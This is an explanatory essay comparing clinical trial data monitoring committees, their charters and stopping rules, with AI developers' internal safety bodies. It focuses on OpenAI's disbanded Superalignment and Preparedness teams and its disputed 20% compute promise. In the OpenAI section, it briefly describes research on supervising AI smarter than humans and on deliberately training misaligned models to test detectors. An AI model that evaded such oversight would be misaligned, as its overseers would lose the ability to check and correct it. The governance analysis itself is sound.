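# Disbanding, reconstituting and rewriting the charters of AI developers' internal safety bodies, compared with clinical trial monitoring committees

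## Trial monitoring committees and the safety bodies inside AI companies

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts that reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is running and recommends whether it should continue, change or stop. Companies that develop advanced AI models have set up safety teams and committees with a similar job. These bodies study how dangerous a model might be and advise or rule on whether to release it. Both kinds of body work for an organisation that stands to gain from a favourable answer, but AI companies can change theirs more easily. Before a trial starts, the sponsoring company and the committee agree a charter that sets the committee's membership, duties and decision rules, and the charter is hard to alter once results come in. Since 2023, AI developers have dissolved several of their safety bodies, replaced people in others and rewritten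 the policies under which they work. The managers who made these changes were usually the ones whose decisions the bodies were meant to inform.

### What a data monitoring committee does

A large trial can run for years, and long before it ends the results may show that a treatment saves lives or harms people. In 1967 advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed that a formal committee of outsiders watch for this, because they thought the people who had designed and run a trial might not judge worrying early results with full objectivity. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, recounts this history in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). That was still its guidance in July 2026, when the intended replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), remained a draft. Most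 trials have no such committee. The FDA recommends one for trials that compare rates of death or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for emergency research exempt from informed consent.

The company or institution that runs and pays for the trial (its sponsor) usually chooses the committee's members. There may be as few as three, mostly doctors in the relevant specialty, with at least one statistician. Doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve on the committee, because knowing early results might change whom they recruit. At each interim analysis, carried out before the trial has ended, the members look at unblinded data, which show how each treatment group is doing and which almost nobody else may see.

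*A Sponsor's Best Practice and Operating Principles to Manage Data Monitoring Committees*, by Birck, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), describes the routine at Novo Nordisk, the drug maker where they work. A committee there typically meets two to four times a year. Company staff attend an open session, where they answer questions and discuss only blinded data. They then leave, and the members review the unblinded data with a statistician from an outside firm. The staff return to hear the recommendation, and the chair has 24 hours to send a signed copy.

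A sponsor's financial stake is an obvious reason to keep it from seeing a trial's interim results, but the FDA's argument for doing so applies even when everyone acts in good faith. Over several years, a sponsor may have honest reasons to alter a trial, such as a rival drug's approval, slow enrolment or a better test. If the managers who make the change have already seen the interim results, they may be unable to keep that knowledge from influencing their decision, and outsiders cannot measure its influence. The FDA calls the outcome "unavoidable, but unmeasurable bias". A sponsor that has stayed blinded can make the same change without losing people's trust in the results.

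A trial of the obesity drug naltrexone-bupropion shows what happens when the barrier around interim results fails. The FDA wanted evidence that the drug did not increase heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and the sponsor enrolled 8,910 patients. The trial's design let a small team from the sponsor see the results after a quarter of the expected events, to apply for approval, while everyone running the trial stayed blinded. Those first results appeared to favor the drug strongly, with 59 events among patients on placebo and 35 among patients on the drug, as Nissen, Wolski and colleagues report in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2016). The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 0.59, or a 41% lower rate on the drug. The company Orexigen put that figure into a patent filing, the patent became public, and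 news outlets took it as proof of a benefit. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending the trial, and the sponsor agreed.

By then the benefit was already shrinking. The hazard ratio was 0.88 at half of the expected events and 0.95 at the last count. Subtracting the first tally from the second gives 43 new events on placebo and 55 on the drug, so the drug group did worse in that period. Because the trial stopped early, it could not show whether the drug raised cardiovascular risk by as much as 40%, and Nissen and colleagues expected a new trial to take at least three or four years. Before the patent appeared, the FDA had already concluded that people on the sponsor's business side knew the interim result, and that the trial could therefore no longer meet the agency's requirement for evidence after approval.

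Despite this protection, a data monitoring committee has little formal power. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) states in *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) that the committee's recommendations do not bind the sponsor, and that the sponsor, not the committee, can stop the trial. But the sponsor cannot easily ignore the committee in private. It should justify and document any refusal, and if it rejects advice to stop, the EMA strongly advises it to tell the ethics committee and the regulator. If the two sides disagree, they should first try to reconcile their views, then bring in outside experts and senior managers who have no part in the trial. If that fails, the committee may see no choice but to go to the ethics committee or the regulator itself. Some trial protocols include a reporting duty. *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based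 treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, the protocol for a Dutch trial of care for teenagers with bowel disease, requires a sponsor that departs from any part of the committee's advice to send that advice to the ethics committee with its reasons for departing from it.

Some specialists would hold sponsors to a stricter standard. The 2026 article *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* says that sponsors should not override recommendations at all. That describes good conduct, but regulators still leave the decision to the sponsor and hold that others should be able to see when it has gone against the advice.

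Monitoring committees are not completely independent. The FDA treats independence as a matter of degree, since the sponsor generally selects the members, gives them their task and pays them. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, gives two examples of the problems this can cause. The chair of the committee for one important trial of the painkiller Vioxx had significant financial ties to the drug's maker, which later withdrew it over heart risks. In the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large government-funded trials, officials of the US heart institute that sponsored the work sat in on the confidential sessions, refused to let the members confer alone, and at times pressed them about what to recommend. The institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions. Sponsors can also remove members. Birck and colleagues write that Novo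 Nordisk has in rare cases ended a member's contract and appointed a replacement after the member's outside work created what the company considered a conflict of interest. A fair comparison for AI companies is with these committees as they actually operate.

### Four kinds of safety body in AI companies

An internal safety body is any team, advisory group or board committee inside an AI developer that studies, assesses or rules on the risks of its models. In Europe, a group of the developer's own employees would not count as a data monitoring committee, because the EMA reserves that name for committees whose members are all independent of the sponsor. It suggests "safety review committee" for the rest. Drug companies have internal bodies too. At Novo Nordisk, an internal safety committee with members from several departments receives the outside monitoring committee's recommendation and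 decides how to respond. Many AI safety bodies resemble that internal committee more than the outside one.

Research teams look for ways to make future models safe. OpenAI set up the best-known one, its Superalignment team, in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Such teams do not normally help decide whether to release a particular model. Any benefit from their work comes years later, so a company that closes its team may notice no difference at its next release.

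Assessment teams test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. OpenAI's Preparedness team did this work. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the team as assessing the potential for catastrophic risks with the company's models. The nearest counterpart in a clinical trial is the statistician who prepares the unblinded report. The FDA prefers that statistician to be independent of the sponsor, whereas an assessment team's members work for the company whose model they are testing.

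Staff advisory groups review the assessors' findings and recommend a course of action. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews risk reports and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Its formal role resembles that of a data monitoring committee, since both advise but do not decide. However, its members are colleagues of the people who built the model and report up the same hierarchy.

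Board committees consist of company directors and rank above managers. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions. A chief executive can reorganise a team of employees more or less at will, but the board ordinarily decides on changes to a board committee.

Assessment teams, staff advisory groups and board committees all work under the developer's safety framework, which serves as a kind of charter. The framework is a published policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. It sets out what assessors should test for and describes capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or halt. These thresholds are similar to a trial's stopping boundaries, which an interim result must cross before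 the trial ends early. The framework can also specify who reviews the evidence and who makes the final decision. Research teams generally have no equivalent, and their mandate may consist only of a launch announcement and a budget.

A framework is only partly like a charter. At Novo Nordisk, the committee's chair and the sponsor both sign the charter before the first patient receives treatment, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework and may not need anyone else to sign it. A charter also covers a trial with a beginning and an end, while a framework covers one model after another, so whenever the company revises its framework, it already knows a good deal about how its latest models perform.

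Trials may not be the right comparison for AI testing, which has no treatment groups to keep apart and whose results managers have to know in order to act on them. In that respect it is closer to an early-stage drug study, where the investigators see the data as they arrive. The FDA accepts that confidentiality matters less in such studies and expects that they will seldom need an independent committee. But it says an independent committee can make a study both safer and more credible when the investigator is also the product's manufacturer, with strong financial or intellectual incentives, and the risk looks unusually high. Those conditions fit AI developers rather well. The EMA likewise accepts insiders on early-stage safety committees, for their knowledge of the product, as long as there are enough independent members that the drug's developers do not decide alone. Under the current international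 guideline on trial conduct, which the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) completed in January 2025, any committee whose work could affect participants' safety should have written procedures, manage its members' conflicts of interest and document its decisions, whether or not it is independent. Written rules and a record of who decided what therefore carry over to AI without much difficulty, although secrecy about interim results fits AI testing poorly.

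### Disbandment, reconstitution and charter change

A company can alter a safety body in three ways. Disbandment ends the body as a unit, whether the company drops its duties or passes them to others. Reconstitution keeps the body but changes its members, its head or the person it reports to. A charter change keeps the same people but rewrites the duties, thresholds or decision rules they work under.

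Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a safety body has been disbanded, reconstituted or given a new charter. For example, a developer might have a seven-person team that tests every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company's framework might prohibit selling a model until the team has filed its report. The company might then announce that it is "integrating safety testing into research".

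If the team's seven members move to different research projects, the team has been disbanded, even if a research manager takes over its tests. If they stay together and file the same report to the head of research instead of the chief executive, the team has been reconstituted. If nobody moves but the company rewrites the framework, so that researchers run a first round of tests themselves and the team's report can follow the release instead of preceding it, the team's charter has changed. The charter change may well do the most damage, because the team can no longer delay the release even though the organisation chart doesn't change. Disbandment could be fairly harmless if an equally independent group takes over both the tests and the power to delay a release.

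Real cases are as ambiguous as the invented one. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president role in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A new head and a new reporting line suggest reconstitution, but they do not establish whether all the safety duties continued. The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Settling such a dispute requires knowing what work the team did before and who does it now.

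### Five questions about any change

Labels alone do not show how much a change matters. Five questions get closer.

1. Who could make the change? It might be a line manager, the chief executive or the board. The worry is greatest where the person who can alter the body is also the person it advises.

2. Whose consent did that person need? In a trial the sponsor may draft the charter, but the committee has to agree to it, or the other way round. A safety framework may require a vote of the board before any revision, or it may require nothing.

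3. What notice did the company give, and to whom? The FDA may ask to see a trial's charter well before the first interim analysis. An AI developer might tell its board in advance, publish the new text on the day it takes effect, or leave the public to learn of the change from a newspaper some weeks later.

4. How close did the change fall to a decision that the body governed, such as the release of a model that was near a capability threshold? Closeness proves nothing about motive. People who write frameworks learn from hard cases, and a revision straight after one may simply be a repair. The difficulty is the same as with a sponsor that has seen its interim data: outsiders cannot separate the repair from the convenience, and the company may not be able to either.

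5. Where did the duties go? A good answer names the person or group now doing the work, and shows that they have the same access to models and the same standing to object. "Safety is everyone's responsibility" is not an answer of that kind, because it leaves no one in particular who has to file the report.

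## How a trial monitoring charter is fixed and what it takes to change it

No law stops a drug company from rewriting a monitoring charter halfway through a trial. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required. Charters are still hard to change, because most sponsors want the FDA to accept the trial as proof that a drug works, and it may not do so if the rules changed after somebody saw the results. The power to propose new rules therefore stays mainly with the sponsor, which is blinded to the results, rather than with the monitoring committee, which sees them.

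### Drafting, agreement and timing

Whichever side drafts the charter, the other has to agree to it. Many drafts start from a template. A widely used one is the model charter that DAMOCLES, a British research group, published in *The Lancet* in 2005. It has headings to fill in for each trial, such as whether the committee advises or decides, who chooses the chair, and what happens if the committee disagrees with the body it reports to.

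The sponsor, or a steering committee of investigators and company staff that runs the trial for the sponsor, usually proposes the statistical rules for when to look at the data and how strong a result would justify stopping. The FDA advises that the monitoring committee review these rules before they become final, so that members accept them as their guide. It also sees advantages in holding the committee's first meeting before the trial begins. Members can then ask for changes to the protocol (the trial's full written plan) and the consent form. They can also object to the stopping rule before any trial data exist, so no one will suspect that the data prompted the objection.

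In its 2024 draft, the FDA asks sponsors to have the charter ready, with every member's documented agreement, before anyone carries out an interim analysis, and preferably before the trial opens and the first patient enrols. Only the first deadline is firm. Signing the charter three months after the first patient enrols does no harm to the statistics, as long as nobody has yet compared the treatment groups. The 2006 guidance sets a similar deadline for the protocol's account of the interim analyses, which "should be complete before the conduct of any unblinded interim analyses".

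The ICH guideline E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), was the model for both FDA texts. Under E9, the schedule of interim analyses and the stopping rules should be in the protocol, or in an amendment made before the first interim analysis, and the monitoring committee should write or approve them. E9 warns that any departure from the planned procedure could invalidate the trial's results. If the trial has to change, the sponsor should amend the statistical procedures as early as possible and discuss how the change affects the conclusions.

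### What the charter contains

Charters have become longer and more detailed since 2006. That year the FDA observed that committees "typically operate under a written charter", but its 2024 draft guidance recommends one for every committee.

A charter that follows the draft's model sets out the questions the committee must answer and the recommendations it can make. It gives the meeting schedule, the conditions for calling an extra meeting, and the number and kinds of members needed for a quorum. Much of the rest concerns confidentiality. The charter should name who prepares the unblinded analyses, who outside the committee may read them, and who may attend each part of a meeting. It should also contain the criteria for stopping the trial early, which the statistical analysis plan repeats.

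Under the draft, the charter should also state that members have no role in redesigning the trial once they have seen unblinded data. A redesign might be needed if, for example, a rival company publishes results that support using a different endpoint (the outcome by which the trial judges the drug) or a different group of patients. The FDA wants the blinded sponsor or steering committee to propose such a change, since the members' knowledge of the data could bias their choice. Members can still recommend safety changes, such as a lower dose, tighter entry criteria or the end of one treatment arm.

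### Appointing, replacing and removing members

The FDA expects the sponsor or steering committee to vet members before appointing them. The agency is wary of people who have a financial stake in the outcome or are known to hold strong views about the treatments. The charter should explain how the sponsor will check whether a member also serves on a committee for a competing product. In long trials some members will leave, so the FDA suggests appointing more people than the work needs. It also suggests that the sponsor look for a chair who will commit to the whole trial.

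Charters based on the DAMOCLES template often say what happens when members stop attending. A member who misses two meetings must say whether they wish to stay, and one who misses a third is replaced. This rule lets the sponsor replace an absent member without raising suspicion that the real reason was how that person voted.

The 2006 guidance does not discuss removing members or disbanding a committee. The 2024 draft lists "Procedures for adding or removing members when appropriate or for disbanding the DMC" (data monitoring committee) among the minimum contents of a charter. Those procedures should include telling the FDA about the change and the reasons for it.

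The draft offers limited protection against dismissal because it gives neither the FDA nor the remaining members a veto, though the FDA would learn of a dismissal and could question the sponsor about it. A sponsor could write a charter that lets it dismiss the committee at will, provided that the members agreed to that text when they joined. The main deterrent is that the sponsor would have to explain the dismissal to the agency that later decides whether to approve its drug.

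### Who has to approve an amendment

Neither the 2006 guidance nor the draft specifies who must approve an amendment to the charter. Since both sides had to agree to the original, presumably both must agree to a new version. Charters commonly carry a version number and a signature page, so a later reader can check which text applied at each interim analysis.

Some changes need little formality. The FDA accepts that the format of reports to the committee may change as members gain experience, and it wants members to have any additional analyses they consider important. These changes give the committee more information without altering how the trial tests the drug.

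The parts of a charter that could bias the result are harder to change, because they also appear in the protocol or the statistical plan. A sponsor that wants a new endpoint or stopping rule has to amend those documents as well. It must submit protocol changes to the FDA, and the ethics boards that oversee the trial's sites normally have to approve them before they take effect. If patients face an imminent danger, the sponsor should act without waiting for approval. The FDA says that an unplanned design change that unblinded results may have influenced is "discouraged without first discussing with FDA". The sponsor and the monitoring committee can still agree on such a change, but by then the FDA, which is independent of both, has heard the reasons for it.

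FDA staff also generally stay blinded to interim results, so that the results cannot influence how they review a request to change the protocol. If a sponsor bases its request on interim data, the FDA will typically ask to see the same data.

The FDA warns that someone who has seen the results may also reveal them unintentionally through a facial expression. It pays particular attention to the statistician who prepares the committee's reports. If that person also attends a meeting about the size of the trial, they know which option would make the drug more likely to succeed, and the agency thinks they could hardly give an opinion free of that knowledge. It therefore recommends that a trial's main statistician take no further part in managing the trial after taking on the interim analyses.

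### Choosing a stopping rule after seeing the result

Changing a rule late can do a lot of damage even when both the old rule and the new one are respectable, as an example shows. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, and the committee looks at the results five times at equal intervals. At each look the statistician calculates a z-score, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the size of difference that chance typically produces. If the drug has no effect, a single test gives a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, which is the false-positive risk most trials accept. If the committee applies the same limit at all five looks, the chance that at least one z-score goes beyond it rises to about 14%.

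Statisticians bring the total back to 5% by requiring stronger results at each look. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stopping boundary every time. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls, so that only an overwhelming result can stop a trial early and the last test is almost an ordinary one. The boundaries for five looks are as follows.

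| Look | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

At the second look, the z-score is 2.6. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the trial continues because 2.6 is below 3.23. Under Pocock's rule, it can stop with a finding that the drug works. A sponsor could properly have chosen either rule before the trial started.

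If nobody settled on a rule in advance, someone who sees a z-score of 2.6 at the second look can adopt Pocock's rule and claim success. If the z-score instead stays low for four looks and finishes at 2.2, the same person can adopt the O'Brien-Fleming rule, which requires only 2.04 at the end, even though the trial would have failed under Pocock's rule. In effect, this person is using the last column of the table, which no statistician designed to have a 5% risk of a false positive.

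The risk must be above 5%, since the last column includes every false positive that Pocock's rule would produce and some that it would not. It cannot exceed 10%, because each rule contributes at most 5%. Many chance results would cross both sets of boundaries, so the true figure is about 7%, though the trial's report would still give 5%.

The 7% figure depends on knowing that there were exactly two rules to choose from. In a real dispute, outsiders would not know which other rules the sponsor might have adopted if the results had been different, so they could not calculate the true risk.

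Late decisions about other parts of a trial cause the same problem. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline on trials with planned changes partway through, gives the example of a sponsor that changes the number of patients based on how well the drug seems to be working. If the sponsor then analyses the trial in the ordinary way, the risk of a false positive can more than double.

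### Departures that do less harm

A committee may let a trial continue after a result crosses a stopping boundary, and the FDA expects the sponsor to tell members to use their own judgement. They might continue if the drug clearly prevents heart attacks but a worrying number of patients have developed liver damage. Continuing in that case cannot create a false claim that the drug works, because the drug still has to pass later tests. But the FDA warns that if a trial stops for benefit before a result reaches the boundary, it can no longer keep to its planned false-positive risk and its results may be hard to interpret.

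The committee also needs less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Rules for stopping a trial because the drug seems ineffective are flexible for a similar reason. ICH generally recommends that these "futility" rules be nonbinding, so that a committee can continue the trial despite a poor interim result without raising the risk of a false positive. Some statisticians have proposed binding rules, which make it slightly easier for the drug to pass its other tests but require the sponsor to commit to stopping if the futility rule is met. A sponsor that breaks this commitment loses control of the false-positive risk.

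The direction of a departure from the charter therefore matters more than the departure itself. A committee can start requiring stronger evidence of benefit halfway through a trial without doing much harm, but accepting weaker evidence can ruin the result. The same distinction is useful for judging changes to an AI developer's safety framework.

### Moving the dates of the looks

The boundaries in the table assume five looks at equal intervals. Actual trials seldom keep to that schedule, because recruitment slows down or the members cannot all meet on the same date. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a way to move the looks while still controlling the risk. Before the trial starts, its statisticians choose a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% risk the committee may have used by the time any given fraction of the data has arrived.

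One such function, designed to behave much like Pocock's rule, is 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), where t is the fraction of the data collected so far and e is about 2.718. The total spent is 1.48% when t is 0.2 and 2.62% when t is 0.4, which leaves 1.14% for a second look at that point. If a delay pushes the second look back to t = 0.5, the total by then is 3.10%, which leaves 1.62% for that look, and the statistician calculates a new boundary to match. The total at the end of the trial is always 5%, however many looks there were.

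A function modelled on the O'Brien-Fleming rule spends far more slowly. At five equally spaced looks, its running total is less than 0.001% after the first, then 0.08%, 0.76%, 2.44% and 5%. The sponsor and committee must still choose between the two functions in advance. Someone who could switch between them after seeing the data would have the same advantage as the person using the last column of the table.

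ICH accepts methods that allow some flexibility in the timing of interim analyses, and cites the scheduling of committee meetings as one reason they are needed. The timing should not change because of the effect the committee has just seen. If the second analysis falls just short of its boundary and the members decide to look again in a month because of that result, Lan and DeMets's calculation no longer guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, since it assumes that the timing does not depend on the size of the effect.

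This line can be hard to enforce in practice, because a committee may need an extra meeting to discuss a safety concern and will probably also see how well the drug is working. It helps if the charter sets the conditions for extra meetings beforehand, so that a later reader can check the stated reason for a meeting against them.

### Changes that the sponsor plans in advance

In an adaptive trial, the sponsor decides beforehand which parts of the trial may change and which interim results would change them. ICH requires these possible changes to be "pre-specified in the clinical trial protocol prior to initiation of the trial". Its definition of an adaptive design therefore excludes amendments that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected results.

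A trial might start with two doses of a drug and drop the less effective one at an interim analysis. If the planners expect no safety problems, they might write a rule that considers only effectiveness. The interim data could then show that the doses work about equally well but that the higher one has an unexpected side effect. ICH recommends statistical methods that allow the committee to depart from the rule in such a case. It also recommends that the plan acknowledge this possibility and outline the factors that might justify a departure. If the chosen method works only when everyone follows the rule exactly, the protocol should state this.

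The FDA wants the committee's members, or a separate adaptation committee, to discuss these possibilities in detail with the sponsor at the design stage and to settle whether everyone finds the planned responses reasonable. Once the data arrive, their task is to carry out the plan, and they should not look for other features of the trial to change.

Even a planned change can reveal results. If a formula sets the new number of patients according to how well the drug is working, anyone who knows the formula and the new number can work out the drug's effect. ICH suggests keeping the details from the people running the trial by putting them in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter. It also suggests formulas with only a few possible outcomes, so that many different results lead to the same number.

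### Platform trials that keep adding treatments

Platform trials go further, because nobody can list all the treatments they will test at the start. Two large British trials show how monitoring can work when the protocol keeps changing.

STAMPEDE, a trial of treatments for advanced prostate cancer, opened in 2005 with five experimental arms and a control group. In 2011 it stopped recruiting to two arms that used the drug celecoxib, after an interim analysis showed too little benefit. Later that year it added an arm for a newer drug, abiraterone. The investigators compared abiraterone only with control patients who joined during the same period, so results from earlier years could not bias the comparison. The new arm had its own plan for interim analyses, and the plans for the older arms did not have to change.

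The University of Oxford started the RECOVERY trial in March 2020 to test treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, and amended the protocol repeatedly as new candidate treatments appeared. The trial's steering committee had a say in those changes but did not see the interim comparisons between treatments. Those went to an independent monitoring committee, which under the protocol was to judge whether the evidence on deaths was strong enough to affect treatment nationally and worldwide.

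RECOVERY closed two of its arms within days of each other in June 2020, through different processes. The UK medicines regulator asked the monitoring committee to review the hydroxychloroquine data again. The committee advised the chief investigators to look at the unblinded results, which showed no benefit, and the investigators closed the arm. The steering committee closed recruitment to the dexamethasone arm because it judged that enough patients had joined to give a clear answer. It did not yet know the results, which showed that the drug reduced deaths.

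In both trials, the protocol changed often, but the people adding a treatment were not supposed to know the interim results of the unfinished comparisons. This separation is less complete than in an ordinary trial because the treatment arms share a control group. When investigators publish the result for one treatment, everyone learns something about how the control patients are doing in the other comparisons. In its draft, the FDA also asks any other group that adds or drops an arm to tell the monitoring committee, because the change may affect the committee's statistics.

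### The LIGHT trial and the FDA's response

LIGHT was the naltrexone-bupropion trial whose interim results became public through a patent. Its trouble came from results reaching people who should not have had them, not from a rewritten charter, and the stopping rules stayed the same.

The FDA advises a sponsor with a compelling reason to see interim results to discuss the plan with the agency first and work out the least it needs to know. The sponsor should put its questions in writing, preferably as yes-or-no questions, and share the answers only with the few employees who need them. Those employees should not help run the trial. LIGHT's sponsor had such a reason because it was applying for the drug's approval. The question was whether the drug might double the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The company's business staff needed to know, at most, that the answer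 was no, but the patent filing contained the exact estimate.

That estimate looked stronger than it was, and the stopping boundaries help to show why. For two groups of equal size, a rough z-score is the difference in their event counts divided by the square root of the total. The first tally had 59 events on placebo and 35 on the drug, so the z-score is 24 divided by 9.7, or about 2.5. LIGHT's first analysis tested for harm, so no boundary for benefit applied to it. But in a trial with four equally spaced analyses for benefit, the first O'Brien-Fleming boundary is 4.05 and the first Pocock boundary is 2.36. LIGHT's result would have fallen far short of the O'Brien-Fleming boundary and slightly exceeded Pocock's.

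By the halfway point the totals were 102 and 90, and the z-score had dropped to about 0.9. Someone who had chosen Pocock's rule because of the early result would have announced a benefit that the halfway data no longer supported.

When the FDA approved the drug in September 2014, about six months before the patent became public, it required the company to run another cardiovascular trial rather than try to save the existing one with new confidentiality rules.

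## OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI disbanded three teams that worked on the long-term dangers or the purpose of advanced AI. None had a formal say over whether the company could release a model, so OpenAI could close them without changing any rule about releases. The teams also had few written protections. The firmest commitment was OpenAI's promise of computing power when it launched the Superalignment team in July 2023. People were still disputing what the promise meant nearly three years later.

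### Superalignment's task

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. One of the main methods in 2023 was to have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. This works only if the raters can recognise a good answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that existing methods would therefore fail on them.

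The new team aimed to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Other AI systems would help train it by judging work that people found too hard to check. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI gave the effort four years and admitted that it might not succeed.

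Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, ran the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, who was already head of alignment. Leike wrote at the launch that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment ten months later, it therefore also broke up much of its earlier alignment team.

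In December 2023, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a rough stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. But a source quoted in Kahn's (2024) *Fortune* investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said that a shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### What 20% could mean

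OpenAI had promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or just 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total arriving in the fourth year.

The difference is large. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. Over four years, those chips would supply 40,000 chip-years of computing, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

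| Reading of the promise | Chips in each of years 1 to 3 | Chips in year 4 | Chip-years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% in every year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The "20%" could mean 20% of those chips' capacity in each of the four years, or 20% of a single year's capacity spread over four years, which is 5% a year. The first would give the work four times as much computing as the second.

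All these readings count only the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not those it bought later. If its stock had doubled every year, a steady 2,000 chips would have fallen from 20% of the total in July 2023 to 10% a year later and 2.5% by July 2026. OpenAI could have kept its promise in this way even as the share shrank, although the promise sounded like a fixed share of the company's resources.

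About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. Its chips came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for more between budget meetings, managers routinely refused. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s requests for comment.

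In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* that the team had received about 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. If that is a share of the July 2023 stock of compute, the team got at most a tenth of what it was due at 20% a year, or two fifths at 5% a year. But if OpenAI had meant to leave most of the spending until the fourth year, 1% to 2% would have been on schedule.

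This last reading seems strained, since Leike had publicly called 20% "not a small amount" when the team started, but OpenAI's wording doesn't exclude it. A clinical trial's spending function avoids this problem by setting a schedule in advance. OpenAI announced only a total, so the managers who controlled the chips could decide each quarter what the promise required.

### Who the promise was for

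OpenAI dedicated the 20% of computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. This wording is broader than a promise to the Superalignment team, which is how Kahn and many others describe the 20%.

OpenAI later broadened the promise further. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), senators asked whether the company still planned to honour its 20% commitment, which they described as being for AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it did, and that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeated this on 1 August 2024, writing in a post reproduced by NDTV that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

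OpenAI is right that it never promised the whole amount to one team. But "safety efforts" covers much more than superintelligence alignment, the problem it named in 2023. OpenAI then listed its work on ChatGPT's safety, misuse, bias and disinformation separately, and said the new team's work would add to it. If the older work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target without giving superintelligence alignment any more chips. Altman was even vaguer in 2026, when he told the *New Yorker* that the company would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

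The promise was the closest thing Superalignment had to a charter, and OpenAI gave it this wider meaning after disbanding the team, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. The senators could ask about it, but they had no power comparable to the FDA's power to reject a trial's results.

### The end of Superalignment

In November 2023 a majority of OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He remained an employee, but Kahn's sources said he never came back to work and took no further part in running the team. Leike was the only active head for the team's last six months.

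Five of the sources said getting chips became harder after this. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, the shortage existed even while Sutskever was chief scientist and a board member, and losing him as an ally explains less of it than it seems to.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Jakub Pachocki, the research director, replaced him as chief scientist (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike resigned within hours, as Hetzner (2024) reported the next morning in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*. Some later articles date Leike's resignation to Friday 17 May, but that was the day he explained it publicly.

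Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever made no such complaint. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his parting message, in which he expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Sutskever later founded the company Safe Superintelligence (Fortune, 2024).

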